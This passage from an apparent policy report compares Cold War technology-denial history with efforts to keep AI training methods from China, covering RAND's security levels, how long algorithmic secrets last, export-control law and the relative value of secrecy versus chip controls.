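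Congress wrote the group's recommendations into the Export Administration Act of 1979. They were meant to control fewer things more tightly, but by 1982 the official list of militarily critical technologies ran to about 700 pages. After the invasion of Afghanistan, CoCom's members agreed to stop requesting exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration then tightened controls on both products and technical information. It could cite strong evidence from a Soviet agent known as Farewell, who had given French intelligence the Soviet shopping list for Western technology, including the roubles budgeted for each item.

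### The Corson report

Scientists feared that the new controls would extend to their work, and that they might soon need permission to publish or talk to foreign colleagues. The National Academies set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to find out how much the Soviet military was gaining from open science. The panel's report is the study that lists the Soviet chipmaking equipment.

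The panel found that open science accounted for very little of the militarily significant technology that the Soviet Union had acquired. Intelligence officials estimated that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70% of it, by both open and secret means. Most of the rest came from legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organisations. Only "a small percentage" came from contact with scientists and students.

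Six panel members with high security clearances examined the secret evidence. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) also reported no finding of serious damage from open science, but noted that the intelligence agencies had concentrated on larger leaks. Proving damage would have meant tracing a piece of information from an American laboratory, through Soviet industry and into a particular weapon, and analysts could rarely get beyond the first steps. The panel therefore established only that nobody had found serious damage, not that there was none.

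The Soviet Union employed perhaps 100,000 people to sift and distribute foreign technical publications. Deutch and colleagues doubted that this was an effective way to acquire technology. They also found some of the evidence against visiting scientists weak. Certain intelligence officials treated long hours in the library as suspicious, although most American researchers also spent long hours there.

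Corson's panel disagreed with Bucy's group less than one might expect. Both thought that practical know-how mattered more than published theory, and both worried about people learning it from direct contact. The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met four conditions:

- It is developing quickly and moves from science to application in a short time.
- It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production methods.
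- Its transfer would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit.
- The United States is the only source, or every other friendly source has equally secure controls.

Even for research that met all four, the panel usually wanted only mild restrictions, such as giving the government 60 days to ask for changes to a paper. It preferred that the United States stay ahead by doing better research ("security by accomplishment") rather than by secrecy.

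President Reagan largely accepted this in 1985. His directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, said that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. It defined fundamental research as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, excluding companies' proprietary research and industrial development. If national security required control, the government would normally have to classify the work. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned that the directive contained a loophole.

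The policy has since become less open in practice. A summary by AAU, an association of American research universities, lists recent laws that bar defence funding for universities doing fundamental research with certain foreign institutions. In January 2026, the Department of War announced further security measures in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*.

### Chinese jet engines

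Jet engines were the only one of the four industries Bucy's group studied in which American companies reliably kept their know-how from competitors. Few companies made them, and each new engine took a lot of time and money to develop. Four decades later, China was still struggling to make engines for its best fighters.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that catching up with the leading military powers has become harder as weapons have grown more complex. Their argument challenges the "advantage of backwardness," a common idea in the study of international relations that latecomers catch up easily because they can use the leaders' research without paying for it. Before the First World War, Germany managed to build battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. China has found American stealth fighters much harder to match, even with computer espionage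 and modern communications.

Engines show why complexity makes such a difference. The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that even a 0.1% probability of failure is too high for a fighter with a single engine. Suppose this is the probability for each flight. An air force with 100 such fighters, each flying 200 times a year, would then expect

100 × 200 × 0.001 = 20

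engine failures a year.

A complex machine can achieve a low failure rate only if its parts are almost perfect. If an engine has 1,000 critical parts that fail independently, and each has a 99.99% chance of lasting through a flight, the chance that all of them last is

0.9999^1000 ≈ 90%

For the whole engine to be 99.9% reliable, each part would have to be 99.9999% reliable. An engineer with stolen drawings may therefore get nearly everything right and still build an engine too unreliable to fly.

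China began developing its WS-10 engine in the 1980s and bought Russian engines while it worked. In 2021 it displayed J-20 stealth fighters that used a version of the WS-10. Western denial doesn't account for all of that time, because the engine was hard to develop and being able to buy from Russia probably made a Chinese one less urgent.

Poor manufacturing may not have been China's main weakness overall. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* concludes that Chinese factories were no longer an obstacle to building modern weapons, but that applied research was still too weak in most fields. China made up for this with foreign components and technology, acquired through trade and espionage. This need not contradict Gilli and Gilli, since engines and stealth aircraft are unusually hard to build. But it suggests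 that a country with good factories can use stolen designs quite successfully for less complex weapons.

### How far to trust the record

Four cases can't establish a general rule, and in each of them several things changed at once. We can't know what would have happened in the 1940s without Soviet spies or in the 1970s without CoCom. Holloway's estimate of two or three years is an informed guess, and no comparable estimate exists for how much CoCom slowed Soviet computing.

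The historical record probably also makes secrecy look less effective than it was. Historians know much about the spies at Los Alamos because American codebreakers later read Soviet cables, and Soviet archives and confessions supplied the rest. A method that a company kept secret until it was obsolete leaves no such evidence. Undetected thefts bias the record in the opposite direction, though the victim of an important theft usually notices eventually that its rival has the technology.

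The cases also mostly concern states that badly wanted what others were withholding. The table doesn't include governments that decided against a nuclear programme because of its cost, although denial may have worked best in those cases.

Denial can also strengthen a rival. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, over unproven suspicions of disloyalty, and he went on to build missiles for China. Controls on products also led some foreign companies to stop using American components so they could avoid American rules, according to Wallerstein and Snyder, who cite an estimate that export controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. None of this proves that the controls were a mistake, but a fair estimate of the time they gained should subtract any progress they provoked.

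### How AI differs

The most obvious difference is that software costs nothing to copy. A stolen drawing of a turbine blade is useless without a factory that can make the blade, but a stolen training program will run at once on similar chips. When researchers write a method into code, they also make explicit some of the tacit knowledge they needed to get it working, much as the skill of a highly skilled technician ended up in a machine. Someone who steals the program may still not know why it works or how to improve it.

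Small mistakes also usually do less harm in AI than in engines. A slightly wrong training recipe usually produces a slightly worse model, and a developer can find many of the mistakes in small, cheap tests. Soviet bomb designers had neither advantage. Very large training runs are a partial exception because their hardware fails frequently.

Researchers publish much more about AI than governments published about bombs or engines. Even when a company keeps the details of a method secret, news that it works can help rivals choose which approach to pursue, as the Smyth Report helped Soviet engineers. Frontier AI research might easily meet the first three of the Corson panel's conditions for restriction, but it would often fail the fourth, because Chinese developers invent and publish important methods of their own.

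Bucy's advice to concentrate on breakthroughs is also harder to follow in AI, where a breakthrough such as the Chinchilla result can be stated in one sentence.

Chips also differ from plutonium. A country that has enough plutonium for a bomb can keep it for decades, but a rival has to keep acquiring chips to stay near the AI frontier, as Pakistan had to keep acquiring centrifuge parts, so the controls have repeated chances to work.

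The bomb was also a fixed target. Once the Soviet Union had a working weapon, it mattered much less that the Americans had built theirs first. Computers and fighter engines kept improving, so a country that copied one generation was still behind the next. AI could resemble the bomb if a government fears one dangerous capability, or computers and engines if it wants to keep the best model.

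## How well can algorithmic know-how be kept from a rival?

A developer can usually keep an important method from its rivals for a few months, and sometimes for a year or two. Simple ideas reach rivals sooner than complicated engineering does, and a developer often reveals an idea by releasing a product that depends on it. Tighter security can delay leaks, but the strictest measures would make research much harder. The law can do little about a method that is already public.

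### What makes a method easy to steal

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which RAND published in July 2026, is the first systematic attempt to work out what it would take to protect such methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count anything from a prompting trick to a complete training pipeline as an insight, and name four properties that affect how easily an insight can leak.

Algorithmic know-how is harder to protect than model weights partly because it is so much smaller. A thief can memorise the Chinchilla result, but a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. If a data center's outgoing connection carried only 1 megabyte a second, copying them would take 23 days, and somebody might notice. Miles Brundage's early 2025 essay, *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, argues for concentrating on protecting weights partly because they are so bulky.

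Access is how many people need the method to do their jobs. Medium is where the method is kept. A training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of the three. Observability is how much outsiders can learn from the finished product. They may be able to guess part of a model's architecture from its answers and its speed, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

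Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an insight, 38 of them from an earlier RAND study of how to protect model weights. Most of the six new ones work because people can say an insight aloud or read it off a screen. They include drawing a researcher into conversation, approaching a former employee and looking over someone's shoulder. Some of the 44 take very little skill. The experts RAND consulted thought even an amateur could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

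### Five levels of security

The RAND team matched five levels of security to five kinds of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources for one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
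| 3 | Criminal group or dishonest employee | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments with codenames, no personal devices |
| 4 | Leading state agency | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, two people needed to open the most sensitive material |
| 5 | Strongest state agencies, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Separate secure buildings, security clearances |

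(Dishonest employees have much less money than the third row suggests, but they start out inside.)

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good practice that many developers may already follow, and level 3 resembles what defence contractors do. Level 4 would change researchers' daily lives. They would have to report personal relationships, submit papers and social media posts for review, and go through a check when they leave secure rooms. They could work remotely only from approved places and couldn't use AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. The company would also make them take holidays, because irregularities can surface while someone else does their work.

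At Level 5, staff cannot work remotely on protected methods and may have to live on site. Only people with one country's security clearance get access, and nobody can work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Preparing the buildings and clearing the staff can take years. Even then, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that one could plausibly claim such a system would stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

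They illustrate the levels with a researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 3, she gets a summary through a channel that records the transfer. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical material, two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and someone carries it over on a storage device.

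That might be tolerable for an occasional question. But Patel and Han found in experiments that gains from better data and better recipes overlap, so somebody has to study the two together. The RAND team also expects the ban on working across compartments to be especially hard on AI research for this reason.

### Where the levels come from

These levels rest on expert judgement, not on tests of real defences. RAND held a workshop in May 2025 with 20 experts, ten of whom took part remotely in their own time, and later interviewed eight people at more length. The experts answered yes or no to whether each kind of attacker could use each method of theft and whether defences could stop it. RAND converted the combined answers to a five-point scale, then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find levels that were too weak or too strict.

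A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack feasible, not that it would often succeed. Most of the experts worked in security and only one listed AI research as a speciality, so they were a reasonable group to ask about theft but poorly placed to estimate how much the defences would slow research.

The experts mostly agreed on levels 1 and 2, the danger from insiders and the need for compartments. They disagreed about shielded rooms and soundproofing, which those from intelligence agencies mostly considered essential and some from ordinary cybersecurity considered a poor use of money. They also argued about lost productivity. Advocates of strong security generally accepted that it would be expensive, and critics generally accepted that the threat was real, but they disagreed about whether the methods were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

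The RAND team didn't try to settle that question. But its warning that theft could save an adversary years of work relies on the disputed estimate that better algorithms halve compute requirements every eight months.

### What security can't stop

A company can stop a departing researcher from taking files, but the researcher will still remember which experiments failed, and that knowledge alone could save a new employer a lot of compute. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor.

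A company that keeps its methods secret can't stop others from finding and publishing the same ones. If an American laboratory had secretly developed something like DeepSeek's compressed attention, it would have lost most of its advantage when DeepSeek described its version. Releasing an open model also reveals part of its design, because anyone who runs the model needs to know its architecture. But it is hard to tell from the weights how the developer filtered its data or kept its cluster running.

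Rivals can also learn from a successful product that an approach works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A developer that sells such a model can hide how it was trained, but not that letting a model work at length improves its answers. Rivals can also distill the model, gaining some of its ability without learning the method behind it.

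### How long a secret lasts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an insight's shelf life as how long it gives an advantage before rivals discover it or something better replaces it. They expect shelf lives to range from weeks to years but don't estimate them for particular methods. A few cases with known dates give a rough idea.

| Method | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | OpenAI previews o1, September 2024 | Anthropic reproduces the method, as Epoch AI has heard | About 2 weeks |
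| Reasoning models | OpenAI previews o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI previews o1, September 2024 | Anthropic's models begin improving twice as fast, late 2025 | Over a year |
| Predicting protein shapes | DeepMind announces AlphaFold 2's results | A small academic team builds a somewhat weaker version | 7 months |
| Balancing model size and data | Kaplan and colleagues publish the wrong balance, 2020 | DeepMind publishes the Chinchilla result, 2022 | About 2 years |

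A rival can learn a secret quickly and still be behind in using it. For reasoning models, two weeks was enough to get the basic method working, and four months was enough to release a competing product. But Anthropic may have needed more than a year to get the full benefit, if nostalgebraist is right that the company's later speed-up came from the same method.

The Chinchilla case is different because, as far as we know, nobody was keeping a secret. But if a developer had found the right balance between model size and training data in 2020 and told no one, it might have had an advantage for two years, because a simple idea can be hard to find even if it is easy to leak.

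The times for reasoning models and AlphaFold 2 start from a public announcement, which makes them too short. OpenAI had its method for some time before it previewed o1, so

shelf life = time before release + time rivals need to copy it

If OpenAI had the method for six months before the release and DeepSeek needed four more to reproduce it, OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek lasted ten months. Security matters most before the release, when rivals may not know what to look for. A developer could also delay the release, but it would earn nothing from the product in the meantime.

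These cases may still make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because the table can't include a method that no rival has discovered. Publication also doesn't always spread a method quickly. A paper on the RAND team's list of examples described the modern form of mixture of experts in January 2017, but Meta chose not to use it for Llama 3 405B in 2024.

### What the law can do

American trade-secret law protects methods that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The company can sue if they are stolen, and stealing them for a foreign government is a serious crime. A rival may still legally discover the same method independently or work it out from a product it obtained legally. The law is also more useful against a former employee in California than against a laboratory in Beijing.

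American export rules can treat explaining a controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even when both people are in the United States. But the rules exempt published information, and they cover chipmaking much more thoroughly than ways of training models. Extending them to training methods could disrupt the laboratories the change was meant to protect because, as Brundage notes, many people who are critical to American AI companies are not citizens. For the same reason, he thinks requiring clearances for everyone isn't viable.

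Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, proposes using existing law to stop American companies from selling specialised training data to Chinese laboratories. He names Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor as leading suppliers of such data and criticises policymakers for ignoring the industry. Data isn't know-how in the sense used here, but carefully designed tasks can show a buyer what leading developers think is worth training on. Such sales should be easier to police than conversations, because they involve American companies, contracts and payments.

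China has proposed broader limits. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies, covering models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, to its list of controlled exports. Exporters must register transfers of these technologies until the final list takes effect. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure.

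Other listed technologies would need a licence. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), these would include a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten best. Kimi K3 has enough parameters to qualify. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has too few parameters and took only about a tenth of the threshold compute to train, but it qualifies by rank.

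The draft would hardly restrict either model, because it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0, which also has more than 2 trillion parameters, would not be exempt. Future open releases would receive automatic licences, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). A ministry spokesperson said China would remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced.

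The draft mainly restricts selling or licensing unpublished technology to foreigners, running restricted models on servers abroad, and foreign takeovers of the companies that own the technology. 荣 links the draft to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Reversing a purchase does not remove any know-how the buyer has already acquired.

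American developers could therefore keep learning from China's open models and papers. But Beijing may become stricter. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions reports that Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Once developers need a licence for each open release, the government could more easily start refusing licences, even if it grants them automatically at first.

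### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can slow the developer's own research. Suppose its methods normally improve threefold a year. If security slows that progress by 10%, they improve by

3^0.9 ≈ 2.7

and after a year the developer has 10% less effective compute than it would have had. After three years it has 28% less. If security halves the rate of progress, the losses are 42% after one year and 81% after three.

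Brundage considers a 50% slowdown untenable for a company whose competitors are only months behind. He argues that AI research depends on conversation and wide access, that compartmentalizing work leaves fewer people to spot mistakes, and that annoyed researchers may leave for a competitor and take the company's secrets with them. But he thinks most individual measures slow work much less than that, and that better tools will make them less of a burden. Single sign-on, for example, made computer systems safer and easier to use.

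OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026 give some support to both views. Researchers soon put most of the freed chips to other uses, though presumably not their preferred ones.

An AI agent can't take a job with a competitor, so a company that relies on agents might need to tell fewer people its secrets. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with access to a whole codebase could show secret material to staff who aren't supposed to see it. The company would have to restrict what each agent can access, as it does with staff, and the agents would then have less information to work with.

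Secrecy also makes a developer harder to scrutinise. For example, readers have to take much of METR's finding about Anthropic's speed-up on trust, because the company kept most of the best evidence out of the published report. Secrecy can also keep safety methods from spreading. Training a model on people's preferences makes it more capable and better at doing what people want. If the inventors of this method had kept it secret, other developers' models would have been less useful and probably less safe.

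This drawback may be small if evaluators can work inside the company under confidentiality agreements, as METR did. Many safety tests require access to the model but not to its training recipe. Staff can also raise concerns through protected channels, which the RAND team includes at level 2. But a company that controls what evaluators see and publish can hide embarrassing facts as well as valuable methods, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it has hidden.

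The last drawback of secrecy is losing the benefit of other people's open work. This loss could be large, since DeepSeek has published methods that any developer can use. For now, though, an American company can read DeepSeek's papers without publishing anything in return, so it loses little of this benefit by keeping its own methods secret. It would lose much more if Chinese developers stopped publishing in response, or if the Chinese government stopped them.

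## How much would restricting ideas add to chip controls?

Keeping methods from a rival for an extra six months would add about as much to a leader's advantage as strict enforcement of chip controls would add in 2027. Both effects are much smaller than the total gap in chips, so a lack of chips would still be the main constraint on a rival racing for the frontier. Restricting ideas may do more than restricting chips to hinder a small group that wants only one fixed, dangerous capability.

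### Secrets first, chips first, or both

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the strongest case for secrecy. He predicted that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He thought methods were improving about threefold a year, and that American laboratories would be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their methods secret. He argued that the United States was willing to cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars to impose chip controls that perhaps tripled Chinese laboratories' computing costs, yet was letting methods worth as much leak out. He also expected developers to run out of training text. A bigger cluster would then be useless without a new method, and China would be stuck unless it could steal one.

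The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, by the forecasters behind the scenario AI 2027, argues the opposite, that "it all comes down to compute". The forecasters say that developers constantly copy one another, so a large gap in methods can't last, and that finding new methods takes chips anyway. In their model, a thousandfold increase in research talent would speed up progress only 25-fold. They concluded that even if China had two to four times as much talent as the United States, this would hardly matter. That conclusion is doubtful, because if speed rises as a power of talent, the same figures imply that the extra talent would make China's research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, which would be a big advantage if it lasted.

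The two sides disagree partly about whether AI companies can keep their algorithmic ideas secret. Aschenbrenner points to trading firms, which keep secrets that someone could reveal in an hour's conversation. The AI Futures Project replies that many researchers would quit if their company moved them to a secure military base and banned phones.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes better algorithms as a multiplier of compute, "not a substitute for it", and treats every other input as irrelevant if compute is insufficient. Anthropic still wants the government to stop distillation as well as smuggling. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei called export controls the most important policy for American national security, then asked for help protecting "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Anthropic would benefit commercially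 from either policy. The blogger Scott Alexander also supports both policies in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten.

People who think ideas can replace chips don't agree on policy either. Aschenbrenner wanted to guard the ideas. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, lists replacing chips with ideas among the loopholes in chip controls, and concludes that the United States shouldn't rely on them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that controls on chips and hardware won't be enough to stop China from developing advanced AI.

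### What six months are worth

If methods multiply effective compute by g each year, and secrecy delays a rival's access to them by d years, then

value of secrecy = g^d

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a six-month delay creates a gap of 3^0.5, or about 1.7-fold, and a year's delay creates a 3-fold gap. The table compares these gaps with the chip gap in Rhodium's scenarios for 2027. Algorithmic and chip gaps multiply, so their logarithms add, which makes them easier to compare.

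| Advantage | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' secrecy | 1.7 | 0.24 |
| A year's secrecy | 3 | 0.48 |
| Chip gap under looser rules | 7 | 0.85 |
| Chip gap under strict enforcement | 12 | 1.08 |

A leader with 12 times as many chips as its rival and a six-month lead in methods has about 21 times the rival's effective compute. Measured on a logarithmic scale, secrecy accounts for 18% of that advantage. If the leader instead has 7 times as many chips and a one-year lead in methods, its total advantage is still about 21-fold, but secrecy accounts for 36% of it.

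A government choosing between policies should compare what each one adds, and chip controls created only part of the chip gap. Strict enforcement raises the gap from 7-fold to 12-fold, a factor of 1.7, which is the same as six months' secrecy. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which were also spending about a quarter as much on chips as American ones. Together these make a 6.4-fold gap, of which the controls explain a factor of only 1.6. On those numbers, Aschenbrenner was right that leaks could roughly cancel out what the controls gained. The controls may matter more for newer chips, since Adamson and colleagues estimated that approving exports of the B30A alone would shrink the gap in new computing power several-fold.

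The effect of tighter secrecy also has to be measured against the secrecy companies already maintain. If a rival would take four months to reproduce a method under existing security, and tighter security raises that to ten, the added delay is only six months.

Keeping methods secret delays a rival's models for longer when chip controls also work. If a rival's methods improve threefold a year, a six-month delay in methods leaves it with a 1.7-fold deficit in effective compute. If its compute also grows fivefold a year, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and it makes up the deficit in about two and a half months. If chip controls stop its compute from growing at all, making up the same deficit takes the full six months.

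### Changing the assumptions

The benefit of secrecy depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If they improve 1.57-fold a year, as Patel and Han measured for pretraining, six months of secrecy gives only a 1.25-fold advantage. If they improve tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, six months gives a 3.2-fold advantage and a year gives a tenfold one.

Aschenbrenner thought secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times the compute. An advantage that large requires a lead of two to four years at his rate of progress, or one to two years at Ho's. In most known cases where a rival caught up, it took months. Reaching Aschenbrenner's range therefore requires much better security than companies have had, or very fast progress.

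Some algorithmic progress isn't secret. If half of it, on a logarithmic scale, comes from methods that the whole field shares, keeping the rest secret for six months gives the same advantage as having 1.3 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues found roughly this even split when they measured how major developers' small models had improved.

Independent discovery also limits the delay. A company might keep a method secret for two years, but if a rival works it out in four months, the secret puts the rival only 1.4-fold behind, assuming methods improve threefold a year. Cutting the rival off from all outside research would set it back more, but would be far harder because laboratories in both countries still publish. If the cutoff slowed the rival's improvement from threefold to twofold a year, it would be 1.5-fold behind after one year and 3.4-fold behind after three.

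Secrecy matters less for methods that work better at larger scale. Suppose a technique triples the leader's effective compute, but this multiplier halves with every tenfold cut in compute, roughly as the transformer's did. A rival with a twelfth of the leader's compute would get a multiplier of about 1.4, so secrecy would deny it a 1.4-fold gain. Even if the leader published the technique, its lead in effective compute would grow from 12-fold to 25-fold. Secrecy matters more for methods that help small developers most, as careful data filtering may do, because publishing them would shrink the lead.

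Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for large breakthroughs. A method with a multiplier of 10 is worth about as much as the whole chip gap while it stays secret. A new kind of training may also need few chips at first. Amodei thought DeepSeek could probably produce R1 very cheaply once it had V3, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that even a small amount of compute brought huge gains. He expected this to change as developers put more compute into it. Chip controls do little to protect this kind of breakthrough in its first months, when a rival needs the least compute to copy it.

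### Why the labels don't settle the policy

Aschenbrenner warned about running out of text, and Anthropic claims that other inputs are irrelevant without compute. Both views treat know-how and chips as complements, but Aschenbrenner expected a shortage of new methods to hold developers back, while Anthropic expects a shortage of chips. A government that knows that know-how and chips are complements still doesn't know which one its rival lacks.

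The elasticity of substitution helps show how the two policies affect each other. The table applies the CES formula, with equal weights, to a rival that triples its know-how from 1 to 3 by stealing methods. It shows how much the rival's output rises if it has a full supply of chips (1 unit) and if controls leave it with a tenth of that.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from theft with all the chips | Gain from theft with a tenth of the chips |
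|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 87% | 142% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, chip controls also protect ideas, because a rival with few chips can do little with stolen methods. A government with tight chip controls could then leave most methods unguarded. At an elasticity of 2, chip controls make stolen methods more valuable to the rival, so leaving methods unguarded offsets part of the controls' effect. At an elasticity of 1, which the calculation of g^d assumes, neither policy changes the value of the other.

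Even a government that knew the elasticity would need to know which restrictions it could enforce. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that chip-centred controls have persisted because they fit existing procedures well. Agencies can write a performance threshold, require a licence for each shipment and audit a data centre, but they have much less practice at controlling what researchers tell each other.

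Restrictions on ideas can also slow the leader. Aschenbrenner argues that progress at 90% of the normal speed is better than having everything stolen. His argument holds if the rival mainly copies, because a slower leader gives the rival less to copy. If the rival copies with a six-month delay, a 10% slowdown reduces the gap in methods only from 1.73-fold to 1.64-fold. But if the rival makes its own discoveries at the old pace, a 10% slowdown cancels the gain from a six-month delay within five years, and a 50% slowdown cancels it within one.

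### A race at the frontier

When a leading developer has 7 to 12 times as many chips as its rival, the shortage of chips holds the rival back more than a lack of methods does. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that gap would put the rival 9 to 11 months behind even if it had all the leader's methods. Keeping those methods secret for six months would add another two or three months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports a possible lag of up to nine months as Chinese laboratories face export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

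Secrecy would matter more if China put most of its chips into one project. The AI Futures Project imagined a Chinese national effort with 10% of the world's advanced AI compute, against 15–20% for the leading American company. The company would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, even though the United States as a whole had five times as much as China. Keeping ideas secret for six months would then give the company about as large an advantage as its extra chips.

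Secrecy about methods also does not stop distillation. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that China meaningfully lags only on compute, and that its laboratories use distillation to extract American trade secrets. If he is right that compute is the only serious weakness, Chinese developers may gain more from American models' outputs than from American methods. Restricting access to the models would then add more to chip controls than restricting what researchers say. The American Action Forum, a think tank, notes that the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026.

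Anthropic thinks closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. The two measures overlap somewhat, because a laboratory also needs compute to distill a model effectively.

### A fixed dangerous capability

In *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, Hampton (2025) points out that if a government wants to deny a rival a particular capability, and not just stay ahead, algorithmic progress could let the rival get around its chip controls.

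Chip controls leave a larger gap for small groups. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and a group can rent a hundred H100s for a month, which gives it about 10^23 FLOP. The group would have to wait for training methods to become a thousand times as efficient. That would take a little over six years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and three years if it improved tenfold. At 60-fold a year, the top of the range cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), it would take 20 months. The real wait may be longer, since a small group benefits less from methods that depend on scale.

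Chip controls against China barely affect such a group, because a hundred chips are easy to rent in most countries. The group lacks methods. Withholding each new method for six months would add six months to the wait. Permanently keeping half of the progress from outsiders, again measured on the logarithmic scale, would double the wait from six years to nearly thirteen.

Secrecy can't stop the laboratories themselves from reaching a given capability with less and less compute. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an international agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of compute. As methods improve, governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor ever smaller clusters. He thinks they would probably have to restrict some of the research itself to restrain AI for more than a few months, and that algorithmic progress is almost impossible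 to reverse. Inspectors could conceivably track leading researchers and interview them regularly, since there are so few, but some might move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

A group can also obtain a dangerous capability without training a model itself. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If its developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, the group needs neither a large cluster nor the training recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that post-training and prompting methods are cheap enough for individuals to use on public models. So restricting ideas could add more here than in a race at the frontier, but only if developers also keep the weights of dangerous models closed.

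### Leaky controls and better Chinese chips

A stolen method adds more to a rival's effective compute when chip controls leak. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, and leaks narrow its lead over the rival from 12-fold to 7-fold. The rival then has about 14 units instead of 8, and a stolen method that triples effective compute adds 29 units instead of 17. On paper, six months' extra secrecy would make up for the weak enforcement, because it would multiply the 7-fold gap by 1.7, bringing it back to about 12-fold.

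Fixing the enforcement of chip controls looks easier than protecting ideas. The AI Futures Project put the cost at a few hundred million dollars at most, and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that technology for verifying a chip's location could make smuggling negligible. Protecting methods against a major intelligence agency would cost much more and disrupt research. Leaks of chips and of ideas also reinforce each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without enough compute could sell a stolen method to someone with more, and smuggling increases the number of possible buyers.

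Better Chinese chips would have a similar effect, but Washington would find it harder to reverse. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if it becomes strict. According to David Feith, Nvidia's leading chips are now five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

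If the gap in total compute fell to threefold by 2030, as in one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, keeping training methods secret for a year would provide as much advantage as the whole chip gap. But secrets might not last as long by then. If restricting compute slows algorithmic progress, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests it may, a China with plenty of chips could find more of the methods on its own. In the meantime, controls on chipmaking equipment and know-how would probably achieve more than secrecy about training, since they affect how soon China gets those chips.

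### AI that does the research

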